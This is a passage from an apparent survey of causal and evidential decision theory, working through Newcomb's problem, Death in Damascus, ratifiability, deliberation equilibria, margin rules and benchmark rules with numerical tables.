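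Baccelli's motivation comes from moral hazard. A manager can make high profits more likely by working harder, but the effort lowers her utility, and the two effects may cancel out. They must cancel exactly for her preferences to satisfy Savage's axioms. If the probabilities changed with her choice but the utilities did not, her preferences would violate the axioms. So choices that satisfy the axioms do not show that a person believes the states are independent of her actions. An observer needs other evidence to learn this, but the person herself can consult her own beliefs about what causes what.

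### Arguments for the causal view

The basic argument is the dominance argument, restricted to states the decider cannot influence. Suppose a friend can see into the second box. Whether he sees a million or nothing, he will hope she takes both boxes, because that will leave her $1,000 richer. The decider knows this without knowing what he sees, and it would be odd for her to act against advice she is certain he would give. The evidential theorist has to say that the friend's advice is right given his information but wrong given hers.

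Two recent results, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, support the causal view without relying on a verdict about a particular case. Bacon (2022) shows that only causal decision theory maximises the expectation of *actual value*, roughly the value of what an option would in fact lead to. In Newcomb's problem, an option's actual value is its payoff given what the second box really contains. Weighting the possible payoffs by the decider's probabilities for whether the box contains the million gives the causal totals. Bacon takes expected actual value to be the basic guide to action, but the result will not persuade somebody who doubts that it is the quantity to maximise.

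Nielsen (2024) shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Newcomb's problem illustrates what can go wrong with other theories. Suppose the decider may look into the second box for free before choosing, and that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate even about people who look. Once an evidential chooser has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. She therefore values looking at $11,000 and choosing without looking at $990,000, and would pay up to $979,000 to avoid free information. A causal chooser takes both boxes either way and has no reason to pay. The evidential chooser can reply that people who look do nearly always find the box empty, which returns the argument to whether good news is worth paying for.

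Causal theorists often say that one should choose the option with the best effects. Hedden (2023) thinks this slogan slightly misstates the idea, which is to choose the option that would have the best outcome. The difference matters when the best option is to do nothing, as in Vassend's example of a computer that works well but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about computers and has no repair shop nearby. It seems clear to her that leaving the computer alone will not affect how it runs and that tinkering with it will make it worse.

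Vassend argues that an evidential theorist cannot say both that leaving a mechanism alone makes no difference to whether it works and that tinkering with it does harm. Suppose a mechanism works whenever two of its parts are in the same state. The first part is equally likely to be in either of its two states, and the second, if left alone, matches it with probability 0.9. If the owner tinkers by forcing the second part into a chosen state, she breaks the link and lowers the probability that the mechanism works to 0.5. If she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will tinker, her overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Given that she goes to see a film instead, the probability is 0.9, so going to the film raises the probability that the mechanism works even though it has no influence on the mechanism. On the causal view, leaving the mechanism alone doesn't change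 its graph or its probabilities, so going to the film makes no difference and tinkering does harm.

The contradiction disappears if the owner is certain that she will not tinker. Even if she is unsure, the evidential theory ranks the film first, by 0.9 to 0.5. Vassend replies that the owner can get those figures only by starting from the undisturbed mechanism and then working out what her tinkering would do, which is causal reasoning. This objection concerns where evidential theorists get their probabilities and does not show that their rule picks the wrong option.

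### Betting on the laws of nature

Ahmed's case of Suzie, who bets on the causes of her own choice, is one of several objections from determinism. The philosopher Adam Elga has stated another as a proof, which Fusco sets out and tries to answer. Suppose the decider is very confident in D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. She can raise her hand or keep it down, and she faces two problems.

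In the first, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. Since she is confident of D, it seems she should raise her hand.

The second is a Newcomb problem. Let H be the proposition that the distant past was such that, under D, she will raise her hand. She receives a large sum if H is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. She cannot influence the distant past, so a causal theorist tells her to keep her hand down.

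Elga proves that no single set of probabilities supports both answers. Write P_up and P_down for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and on the supposition that she keeps it down. The first answer requires P_up(D) > P_down(not D). The second requires that P_up(H) be no greater than P_down(H), since otherwise a small enough bonus would not make up for the lower chance of the large sum. But if she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, so P_up(H) is at least P_up(D). If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false, so P_down(H) is at most P_down(not D). Putting these together,

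P_up(H) ≥ P_up(D) > P_down(not D) ≥ P_down(H)

which contradicts the second requirement.

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes the causal view. As a person deliberates, her beliefs about what she will do may change, and so may her beliefs about what a good predictor has foreseen. In one of Fusco's examples, a traveller can stay in Hoboken or ride to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. If she starts out 75 per cent sure that she will stay, she values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if the prediction was that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is now worth $5 more whatever she believes, so she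 leans towards going and becomes surer that the predictor foresaw it. The traveller therefore ends with different beliefs in the two problems, although she started with the same ones.

The two bets on D work in the same way. Elga's proof shows that no single set of *final* probabilities supports both answers, but a decider who starts with one set can still reach both. If she faces both problems at once, their prizes combine to make a new problem, in which keeping her hand down dominates only if the bonus is larger than the prize for betting correctly on D. If the bonus is smaller, the causal view does not require either act.

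This reply does not help with Suzie. Bet 1 is better for her by $9 whether or not the proposition is true, so no change in her beliefs during deliberation will make a causal theorist recommend Bet 2. Joyce answers such cases differently. If D is true, one of the options is impossible for her, though she does not know which. She therefore faces a real decision only if D is false, and can ignore the columns in which it is true. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment takes Ahmed's examples to support the evidential view and Newcomb's problem to support the causal one, and concludes that a new theory is needed. He proposes to judge an option by how probable a good outcome is in the possible worlds where the decider chooses it and everything her decision does not affect is as it actually is.

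### Could a causal theorist take one box?

Spohn had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality was a sign of "poor rationality". He now argues that taking only one box is rational even under causal decision theory, if the decision maker draws the causal graph correctly.

Spohn starts with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers somebody $10,000 for having formed, by midnight, the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks whether the person has formed the intention, and the money does not depend on whether she drinks. At noon she will have no reason left to drink, and anybody who foresees this seems unable to form the intention. Spohn replies that she should decide before midnight and then stop reconsidering. Her decision is a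 common cause of the scanner's reading and of the drinking. Deciding to drink therefore brings about both the $10,000 and some sickness, which by causal standards is better than getting neither.

Spohn applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. He suggests that the decision itself influences the prediction, while Eells's defence had a hidden factor causing both the prediction and the choice. Deciding on one box then causes the being to put the million there, without backwards causation, so the chooser should decide on one box. Spohn compares this with a smoker whose *desire* to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. She would be better off without the desire, whereas Fisher's smoker gains nothing by quitting.

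This requires the decision to come before the prediction, but people usually imagine the decider making up her mind in front of the boxes. Spohn says she may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He thinks commitments can be like the many beliefs people hold without ever having thought about them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. Someone who really is undecided when the being makes its prediction cannot influence it by deciding later, so the causal formulas still recommend that she take both boxes.

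## When choosing an option makes another look better

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates, so causal decision theory ranks it first however likely the decider thinks each state is. When no option dominates, the ranking depends on the probabilities she assigns to the states. If the states are also correlated with her choice, she cannot estimate those probabilities without some idea of what she will do.

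### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper gave the standard example in 1978, adapting a much older tale. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes their version. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks in advance from very reliable predictions, and a person dies if he is in the city listed for him.

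Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, starts the story in Aleppo and gives survival a utility of 1,000:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

Let p be the probability the man assigns to Death being in Aleppo. Staying has a causal value of 1,000(1 − p) and going has a causal value of 1,000p, so by the causal rule he should stay if p is below one half and go if it is above. But Death predicts so well that p is nearly equal to the probability the man assigns to staying. If he expects to stay, going has the higher causal value, and once he expects to go, staying does. This pattern, in which leaning towards an option makes another look better, is called decision instability. The evidential rule is stable here and treats the options as tied, since he will almost certainly meet Death whichever city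 he chooses.

Now suppose the man is fond of Aleppo, where his friends and family live. If he has to die, he would much rather die there than alone in Damascus after a hard ride through the desert. Staying is now worth 100 more in each state:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

The causal values are

EU(stay) = 100p + 1,100(1 − p) = 1,100 − 1,000p

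EU(go) = 1,000p

They are equal when 2,000p = 1,100, or p = 0.55. The causal rule recommends staying when the credence p is below 0.55 and going when it is above. The man's attachment to Aleppo has raised this threshold only from 0.50 to 0.55. Podgorski thinks that intuitively the man should simply stay. The evidential rule also recommends staying, which it values at 100, compared with 0 for going.

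### Egan's cases and a coin for sale

Andy Egan published several cases of this kind in 2007 as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In one, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. The probability that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.04 if he does not. Since he is almost certain that he won't press, he currently thinks the probability that he is a psychopath is about 0.05. The causal value of pressing is therefore 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, and the causal rule recommends it. If he decides to press, that probability rises to 0.95 and the value of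 pressing drops to 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85.

In another of Egan's cases, Mary is thinking of shooting her rival Alfred. A certain brain lesion makes people more likely to attempt murder and also ruins their aim. Joyce (2009) supplies the frequencies in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. Thirty per cent of people like Mary have the lesion. Of those with it, 70 per cent shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and they always hit. Hitting Alfred is worth 10, missing him −10 and not shooting 0.

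Out of 100 such people, 21 shoot with the lesion and 7 shoot without it, so the probability of the lesion given shooting is 21/28 = 0.75. Among the 72 who refrain, 9 have the lesion, so the probability given refraining is 9/72 = 0.125. Mary initially gives herself a 0.3 probability of having the lesion, which makes shooting worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If she decides to shoot, that probability rises to 0.75 and shooting is worth −5. If she decides to refrain, it falls to 0.125 and shooting is worth 7.5. Egan concludes that causal decision theory recommends acts that the decider confidently expects to turn out worse.

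Arif Ahmed adds a coin to Death in Damascus. For a fee of 1, the man can let the coin decide where he goes, and Death cannot predict how it will land. He then escapes with probability one half wherever Death is, so buying the coin is worth 0.5 × 999 + 0.5 × (−1) = 499. In the symmetric case, staying and going each have an evidential value of about 0, so under the evidential rule he should buy the coin at any fee below 500. Under the causal rule, staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and going is worth 1,000p, where p is the probability that Death is in Damascus. One of these is always at least 500, and the coin is worth 500 minus the fee, so he should refuse it even at a fee of one cent. Ahmed compares the man's position to playing hide-and-seek for high stakes, where it is better to face an opponent who cannot predict where you will hide.

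### Requiring a ratifiable choice

One response is to evaluate an option on the supposition that one has chosen it. Write V_X(Y) for the causal value of Y given that X is chosen:

V_X(Y) = Σ P(K | X) · u(K, Y)

As before, each K is a dependency hypothesis. V_X(Y) combines the probabilities the decider would have on learning that she had chosen X with the consequences of Y. In Paul's case, V_press(press) is −85. An option X is *ratifiable* if V_X(X) is at least as high as V_X(Y) for every alternative Y.

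Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to bring the evidential view closer to the causal one. In his version, the decider supposes that she has made a final decision and asks whether the act still looks best. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes passes this test. Later writers changed the definition because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person may fail to carry out what she decides, so a decision and the act it selects can have different consequences. For example, driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way home, but deciding to do so may be a bad idea if the water might be too deep for the car. Paul Weirich and William Harper therefore defined ratifiability by supposing the act itself, as the formula above does, and used the causal formula to calculate its value.

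The requirement addresses Egan's complaint by taking account of what a choice reveals about its own results. Pressing is not ratifiable for Paul because V_press(press) is −85 and V_press(refrain) is 0. But refraining isn't ratifiable either. If he refrains, he is probably not a psychopath, and pressing would have been worth 10 − 100 × 0.04 = 6, more than the 0 he gets by refraining. The man in Aleppo and Mary have no ratifiable option either. If only ratifiable options are permissible, none of the three has a permissible option. The rule could allow every option whenever none is ratifiable, but then Paul may press the button and the man may ride to Damascus, where he would die alone.

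Randomising sometimes helps. If the coin is fair and free, and choosing to toss it leaves the man thinking Death equally likely to be in either city, all three options are worth 500 and tossing is ratifiable. Tossing is no longer ratifiable if the coin costs anything or if, in a variation Weirich suggested, Death hunts down people who randomise. Randomising doesn't help Mary either. Joyce points out that deciding to let a random device choose gives her no evidence about whether she has the lesion. Her probability stays at 0.3, so shooting with probability q is worth 4q, less than the 4 that simply shooting is worth.

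A ratifiable option can also be poor. Gallow discusses Skyrms's case of three shells and a perfect predictor. One shell always hides $1. If the predictor foresaw that the decider would choose it, the other two are empty. If he foresaw that she would choose one of the others, he put $9 under that shell and $10 under the remaining one. The sure dollar is the only ratifiable choice, because anybody who takes $9 could have had $10. It seems perverse to choose $1 over $9 for that reason.

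### Deliberating until neither option looks better

Skyrms models how deliberation continues when a decision is unstable. The decider values the options, raises her credence that she will choose those that look better, revises her beliefs about the states, and values the options again. Under one rule he considers, her new credence in each option is her current credence multiplied by the option's value and divided by the status quo, which is the average value of all the options weighted by her current credences. The rule works only if the values are positive.

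Suppose that the man who is fond of Aleppo starts out 90 per cent sure that he will stay, and treats Death's prediction as certain to be right. Staying is then worth 1,100 − 900 = 200 and going 900. The status quo is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 900 = 270, so his new credence in staying is 0.9 × 200/270 = 0.67. Repeating the calculation gives:

| | Credence that he will stay | Value of staying | Value of going | Status quo |
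|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 200 | 900 | 270 |
| After one step | 0.67 | 433 | 667 | 511 |
| After two steps | 0.57 | 535 | 565 | 548 |
| After three steps | 0.55 | 548 | 552 | 550 |

The process settles at a credence of 0.55 in staying, where both options are worth 550 and he has no reason to favor either. Other update rules may swing back and forth, but Armendt says they also settle if the changes become smaller over time.

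Joyce argues that causal decision theory, properly understood, recommends acting only at such an equilibrium. A decider's current beliefs determine how she should *evaluate* her options, but she should not act on the evaluation until it includes all the relevant information she can freely get, including information about what she is inclined to do. She should also be confident that she will choose an option with maximal value. Mary's initial preference for shooting fails both tests, because it depends on her being unlikely to shoot and gives her a reason to think that she will.

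Frank Arntzenius also holds that a rational person acts from an equilibrium, but he and Joyce disagree about regret. For Arntzenius, foreseeable regret counts against a choice. He connects this with the idea that if a person expects only to learn more, she should already want what she expects to want later. On his account, the man's credences at equilibrium are a kind of mixed act, and a rational person is always at the equilibrium, so she never foresees regret. Joyce accepts that the man will regret whichever city he ends up in, but denies that this makes the choice irrational. At the equilibrium, the man considers both cities equally good, so he may pick either.

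Armendt thinks neither addition is necessary. Causal decision theory evaluates the options at every moment, using the decider's beliefs at that moment. If Mary has to stop deliberating early because she is tired or interrupted, she should act on the beliefs she has then. According to Armendt, Egan mistakenly applied the theory's initial recommendation after Mary's beliefs had changed. Once she expects to shoot, and so to miss, the theory recommends refraining. The intuition that refraining is the *only* rational choice comes from stopping after one step of deliberation, since another step would make shooting look better again.

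These models explain how a causal decider can stop going back and forth, but not why the man should stay in Aleppo. At the equilibrium he may pick Damascus, and if he does, he will almost certainly die there and get 0 instead of 100. Ahmed and the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option. Podgorski similarly asks whether the models have replaced the question of what to do with a question about what to believe. Joyce can answer, following David Velleman, that a decision is a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do, but then the solution depends on a contested theory of decisions.

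### Comparing how much better each option looks

Gallow thinks that what is most troubling about the instability is that the decider can see it coming. The man knows before he chooses that deciding to stay would be evidence that Death is in Aleppo, so a good rule should take this into account from the beginning. The evidential rule does so by comparing V_X(X) with V_Y(Y). These are simply the two options' evidential values, because the probabilities in V_X(X) are conditional on the option being valued. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that this holds even if one starts from Stalnaker's conditionals. If the decider does A, then "if I did A, S would follow" is true exactly when S is true. So

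P(A > S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S | A)

Someone who replaces her current causal beliefs with those she would have after choosing, and changes nothing else, therefore follows the evidential rule and takes one box.

Gallow and David Barnett avoid this by also using the values of the option *not* chosen. Let the margin of X over Y be

m(X) = V_X(X) − V_X(Y)

This measures how much better than Y the decider will think X is if she chooses X. The margin of Y over X is m(Y) = V_Y(Y) − V_Y(X). The margin rule prefers X when m(X) is greater than m(Y). Gallow's reason is that a choice can carry two kinds of news. News about what the world has already provided is no reason to act, and subtracting V_X(Y) removes it. News about how much the act improves on the alternative remains. In thousands of dollars for Newcomb's problem, with an almost perfect predictor, the rule gives:

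| | V_X(X) | V_X(Y) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one box | 1,000 | 1,001 | −1 |
| Newcomb: both boxes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Damascus: stay | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Damascus: go | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Damascus with a fondness for Aleppo: stay | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Damascus with a fondness for Aleppo: go | 0 | 1,100 | −1,100 |

Under this rule, an agent should take both boxes, the options in the original Damascus case are tied, and the man who is fond of Aleppo should stay. He will regret either choice, but he will regret staying less. The rule also works when Death is fallible. In Gallow's version, escaping is worth 10, and the man meets Death with probability 0.6 if he goes to Aleppo and 0.9 if he goes to Damascus. The margins are 4 − 6 = −2 for Aleppo and 1 − 9 = −8 for Damascus, so he should choose Aleppo.

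With two options, the margin rule turns out to be closely related to the ordinary causal rule. The decider's current causal value for any option is an average of its V-values, weighted by her credences in her own acts. If she gives each act a credence of one half, then

EU(X) − EU(Y) = ½ · [m(X) − m(Y)]

So the margin rule picks the option that a causal decider would choose if she thought she was equally likely to choose either. In the man's case, that means comparing 600 for staying with 500 for going. When neither option is ratifiable, the rule also picks the one with more than half the credence at Skyrms's equilibrium, which here is staying, with 0.55. Podgorski justifies the even split by arguing that somebody still deliberating has no more reason to adopt one point of view than the other.

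The margin rule matches Egan's intuition about Paul, but not always the one about Mary. Paul should refrain, since his margins are −85 for pressing and −6 for refraining. But with Joyce's numbers, Mary's margins are −5 for shooting and −7.5 for refraining, so under the margin rule she should shoot, even though shooting would probably go badly. For the rule to favor refraining, the utility of missing would have to be below about −12.9. Under the evidential rule, she should refrain even with Joyce's numbers, because shooting has a V-value of −5 and refraining has a V-value of 0.

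### Where the margin rule parts from the others

Podgorski also gives a case in which the margin and evidential rules disagree and both options are ratifiable. A predictor offers a choice of two boxes. If he predicted box A, he put $10,000 in it. If he predicted box B, he put $1,000 in it and had already paid $1 million into the chooser's bank account. In thousands:

| | He predicted A | He predicted B |
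|---|---|---|
| Take box A | 10 | 1,000 |
| Take box B | 0 | 1,001 |

The evidential rule recommends B, by 1,001 to 10. The margins are 10 − 0 = 10 for A and 1,001 − 1,000 = 1 for B, so the margin rule recommends A. The causal rule recommends A if the chooser's credence that she will take A is above 1/11, and B if it is below.

Podgorski defends taking A by arguing that the only reason to take B is the good news about the bank account, which the chooser cannot change. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has rejected that kind of reason. The defence is less convincing as a reason to forbid B. Someone who takes B will be confident that it was the better choice, and she will also be a millionaire. According to Podgorski, the philosopher Bassett considers both options rational. A small change to the rule would allow this. The rule would permit both options when both are ratifiable,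 and compare margins only when neither is.

In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2023) objects to the margin rule in cases like this. He takes it to be a platitude that a person may always knowingly choose her best option. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, illustrates the conflict. Amelia must take one of two envelopes. If her fairy godfather predicted that she would take the first, he put $1 in it and left the second empty. If he predicted that she would take the second, he put $2 in it and left the first empty. She is certain he predicted correctly. The margins are 1 and 2, so the rule requires her to take the second envelope. But suppose Amelia knows she is going to take the first. She can then work out that it contains $1 and that the other is empty, so she knows she is taking the better envelope. Under the margin rule, her choice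 is still irrational.

Gallow accepts that the rule conflicts with Spencer's principle but argues that causal decision theory does too. Casey faces the same kind of choice, except that the second envelope would contain $100. He is 99 per cent sure that he will take the first, and we assume that he knows he will. The first has a causal value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the second has a causal value of 0.01 × 100 = 1. Causal decision theory therefore requires him to take the second, although he knows that the first is better. The rule Spencer proposed in 2021 requires the same choice.

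This reply assumes that a person can know something without being certain of it. Spencer denies that Casey can know the first envelope is better when the second has the higher expected value. Gallow replies that insurance can be worth buying even for someone who knows they will not need it. If knowledge required certainty, Casey would no longer be a counterexample, since under the causal rule anyone certain of taking the first envelope should take it. But Amelia would also be a weaker counterexample, because if she were certain of taking the first, her probabilities conditional on taking the second might be undefined, and the margin rule might not yield a recommendation. Spencer's objection therefore gives little reason to prefer the ordinary causal rule, though it counts against the margin rule for anyone who finds the principle compelling.

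### Credences about one's own acts

Part of the disagreement is over whether a deliberating person may have credences about what she will do. Levi denies that she may, and his view is a more serious problem for the causal rule here than in Newcomb's problem, where the rule gives a verdict without such credences. If the man in Aleppo has no credence about whether he will stay, he may have none about where Death is. In that case the causal rule gives no recommendation, and the deliberation models have no credences to start from.

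Podgorski surveys several arguments for the prohibition. Spohn argued that credences about acts blur the distinction between acts and states on which decision theory depends. Levi argued that they are incompatible with seeing oneself as free, and Huw Price argued that a person who is still deliberating cannot have enough evidence to form them. Joyce thinks that a deliberating person may have such credences but need not follow the evidence for them, because a free agent can make a belief about her own act true by deciding accordingly, and the decision is itself new evidence. Podgorski illustrates the point with a man who knows that he is lazy and will probably stay in Aleppo. His laziness should not count as a reason to go to Damascus, since he can provide conclusive evidence about where he will be by choosing.

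Gallow describes the opposite case, in which a fairy godmother leaves a cake in the city where she predicts the traveller will go. Her prediction is right with probability 0.9 if the traveller goes to Damascus and 0.6 if the traveller goes to Aleppo. The causal rule recommends Aleppo if the traveller starts out more than 80 per cent sure of going there. If the traveller decides on Damascus instead, her decision is wrong by the rule when she makes it, but once she has made it, the rule requires her to go to Damascus.

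The evidential and margin rules use only probabilities conditional on the acts. Podgorski counts this as an advantage, and notes that a person might have these probabilities without any definite credence in the acts. Whether the margin rule avoids the dispute depends on what stays fixed as Mary deliberates. Joyce describes two ways in which she could revise her beliefs. If the probabilities of the lesion given each act stay at 0.75 and 0.125, she reaches equilibrium with a credence of 0.60 that she will shoot. If she instead holds fixed the rates at which people with and without the lesion shoot, at 0.70 and 0.10, her equilibrium credence is 0.40. Joyce leans towards the second method, on which her lesion limits how likely she is to shoot however strongly she feels inclined to, but says that he has no principled argument against the first.

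The choice of method also affects the margin rule. Under the second method, the probability of the lesion at equilibrium is 0.875 if she shoots and 0.25 if she refrains. The margins become 10 − 20 × 0.875 = −7.5 for shooting and −(10 − 20 × 0.25) = −5 for refraining, so the rule now favors refraining, although it favored shooting before she deliberated. The margin rule is independent of what she expects to do only if her conditional probabilities do not change with those expectations.

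### Why purely causal dependence is stable

All these cases depend on what the choice reveals. Expanding V_X(Y) with Skyrms's formula shows where that information enters:

V_X(Y) = Σ P(K | X) · [Σ P(C | K and Y) · u(C, K, Y)]

X appears only in P(K | X). Since the decider cannot influence K, choosing X can change K's probability only by being evidence about K. The expression in brackets covers everything Y would bring about and does not contain X.

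If the choice gives no evidence about K, then P(K | X) = P(K) for every option X, and V_X(Y) is the ordinary causal value of Y, EU(Y). The margins are EU(X) − EU(Y) and EU(Y) − EU(X), so the margin rule ranks the option with the higher causal value first. The evidential rule gives the same ranking, because V_X(X) = EU(X). The option with the highest value is ratifiable, and leaning towards it does not make another option look better.

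A choice that gives only a little evidence about Death's location need not be unstable either. Suppose Death correctly predicts where the man who is fond of Aleppo will be with probability r, whichever city he chooses. Given that he stays in Aleppo, the expected value of staying minus that of leaving is (1,100 − 1,000r) − 1,000r = 1,100 − 2,000r. Staying is therefore ratifiable if r is at most 0.55. If r is higher, choosing to stay makes leaving look better.

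The AI developer's original release decision is purely causal. Deciding to release the model tells the developer nothing new about who would misuse it or who could steal it. The probabilities of the three dependency hypotheses are therefore the same whichever option the developer supposes it has chosen:

| | Given that it releases | Given that it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Causal value of releasing | −10 | −10 |
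| Causal value of withholding | −5 | −5 |

Withholding is better by 5 in both columns. The earlier cross table gave withholding a value of −20 because it combined withholding with the misuse rate that follows release. Releasing the model causes that rate, so it does not belong in the causal value of withholding. If the developer used the cross table's figures in the margin rule, release would have a margin of −10 − (−20) = 10 and withholding one of −5 − 5 = −10. The rule would then recommend release, repeating the error of the original dominance argument.

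Stability also requires the decider's utilities to stay the same. Anna Kusser and Spohn have shown that an option can cause instability by changing how much the decider values the outcomes, even if it doesn't change their probabilities. In Podgorski's example, a person is choosing which of two children to adopt and judges each option by how good it is for their own child. Whichever child they adopt becomes the one whose interests count, so each choice could be worse than the other by the standard that choice creates, even if every probability is fixed.

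## Three or more options: do verdicts on pairs still fit together?

The margin rule compares two options at a time, so a decider with three options must compare three pairs and then combine the results into one choice. The usual test of whether she has done this sensibly is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* illustrates the principle with a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner offered steak or chicken orders the steak. When the waiter adds that there is also fish, the diner switches to chicken. He doesn't want the fish, so it is hard to see how it could give him a reason to change his order. The principle also matters in practice, because people rarely list everything they could do, and a comparison of two options is worth little if a third option that nobody would choose could reverse it.

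The principle has more than one version. Gallow's is about permissible choices: if X is impermissible when the only alternative is Y, adding Z to the menu does not make X permissible. The version in Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* is about rankings: how X compares with Y depends only on the four numbers V_X(X), V_X(Y), V_Y(X) and V_Y(Y). Neither version implies the other. The evidential rule satisfies both because it values each option separately.

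### Adding up the standpoints

V_X(Y) is the causal value of Y given that the decider chooses X, or Y's value from the standpoint of X. A simple way to extend the margin rule is to add up an option's values from every standpoint and choose the option with the highest sum:

O(X) = Σ V_Y(X)

Here Y ranges over all the options, including X. With two options, A has the higher sum when V_A(A) + V_B(A) > V_A(B) + V_B(B), which rearranges to m(A) > m(B). The sum rule and the margin rule therefore agree when there are two options.

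Podgorski knows of nobody who has defended the sum rule for three options, and he shows why with another story about Death. The man who is fond of Aleppo can now also go to Babylon, where Death's sadistic brother will torture and kill him. If Death predicts Babylon, he leaves the work to his brother and takes a holiday in Aleppo. Death's predictions are practically certain to be right, so the payoffs in each column are also the values from the standpoint of the city he predicts:

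| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Go to Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 | −1,500 |

Without Babylon, Aleppo beats Damascus by 1,200 to 1,000. With Babylon included, Damascus beats Aleppo by 2,000 to 1,300, even though Babylon is the worst option in every column. The ranking changes because including Babylon adds a column that gives Damascus another 1,000 and Aleppo only another 100.

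Dividing each city's sum by three gives its causal value for a man who thinks he is equally likely to choose any of the three cities. The sum rule's mistake is therefore to compare Aleppo with Damascus as if there were a one in three chance that he would ride to Babylon to be tortured.

### Measuring each option against a benchmark

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood evaluates each option only from that option's own standpoint. *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* draws on Gandalf's remark to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* that people cannot decide what times they live in, only what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood concludes that a decision-maker should compare her options within each state of nature and ignore how good one state is compared with another.

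Wedgwood weights the states by their probabilities given the option, as evidential theorists do, and defends this by analogy with belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, and a person may have excellent evidence for it, but it would stop being true if she believed it. She should therefore ask how probable it is on the assumption that she believes it. Wedgwood argues that she should likewise ask how good an option is likely to be on the assumption that she chooses it.

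In Podgorski's notation, the benchmark rule gives each option the score

O(X) = V_X(X) − B_X

where B_X is a benchmark, usually the average value of all the options from the standpoint of X. With two options the score is exactly half the margin m(X), so the rule again agrees with the margin rule. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, counts it as a third kind of expected value beside the evidential and causal kinds, and notes that it seems to give the right answers in medical Newcomb problems, where the evidential kind seems to go wrong.

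This rule handles the sadistic brother correctly, because what happens from Babylon's standpoint no longer affects the scores of the other two cities. But Babylon still counts towards their benchmarks. In another of Podgorski's cases, Death has a helpful sister who is travelling from Babylon to Aleppo. If Death is waiting in Aleppo and the man heads for Babylon, she will catch him on the road and bring him back.

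| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |
| Benchmark (average) | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Aleppo falls short of its benchmark by 300, Damascus by 200 and Babylon by 700, so under the rule the man goes to Damascus. Without Babylon as an option, both benchmarks would be 550, and he would go to Aleppo, which would fall short by 450 while Damascus would fall short by 550. Babylon is never better than either of the other cities, but including it lowers the benchmark for Damascus more than the one for Aleppo, because Babylon looks worse given the probabilities if he chooses Damascus than given those if he chooses Aleppo.

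The rule can even recommend a dominated option. Suppose Death's relatives are holding a reunion in Babylon. If Death goes there, they will find the man wherever he is and bring him to Death. If Death goes to another city and the man is not there, the relatives will kill him only if he is in Babylon.

| | Death predicts Aleppo | Death predicts Damascus | Death predicts Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
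| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Aleppo falls short of its benchmark by about 266 and Damascus by about 366. Given that you choose Babylon, every option is equally bad, so Babylon matches its benchmark and the theory recommends it. This is awkward for a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the main argument for taking both is that doing so dominates taking only one.

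A different benchmark does not solve the problem. Podgorski points out that one could use the highest or the lowest value instead of the average, and that the choice seems arbitrary. Working through the two cases gives these recommendations:

| Benchmark | Death's sister | The family reunion |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | Aleppo | Babylon |
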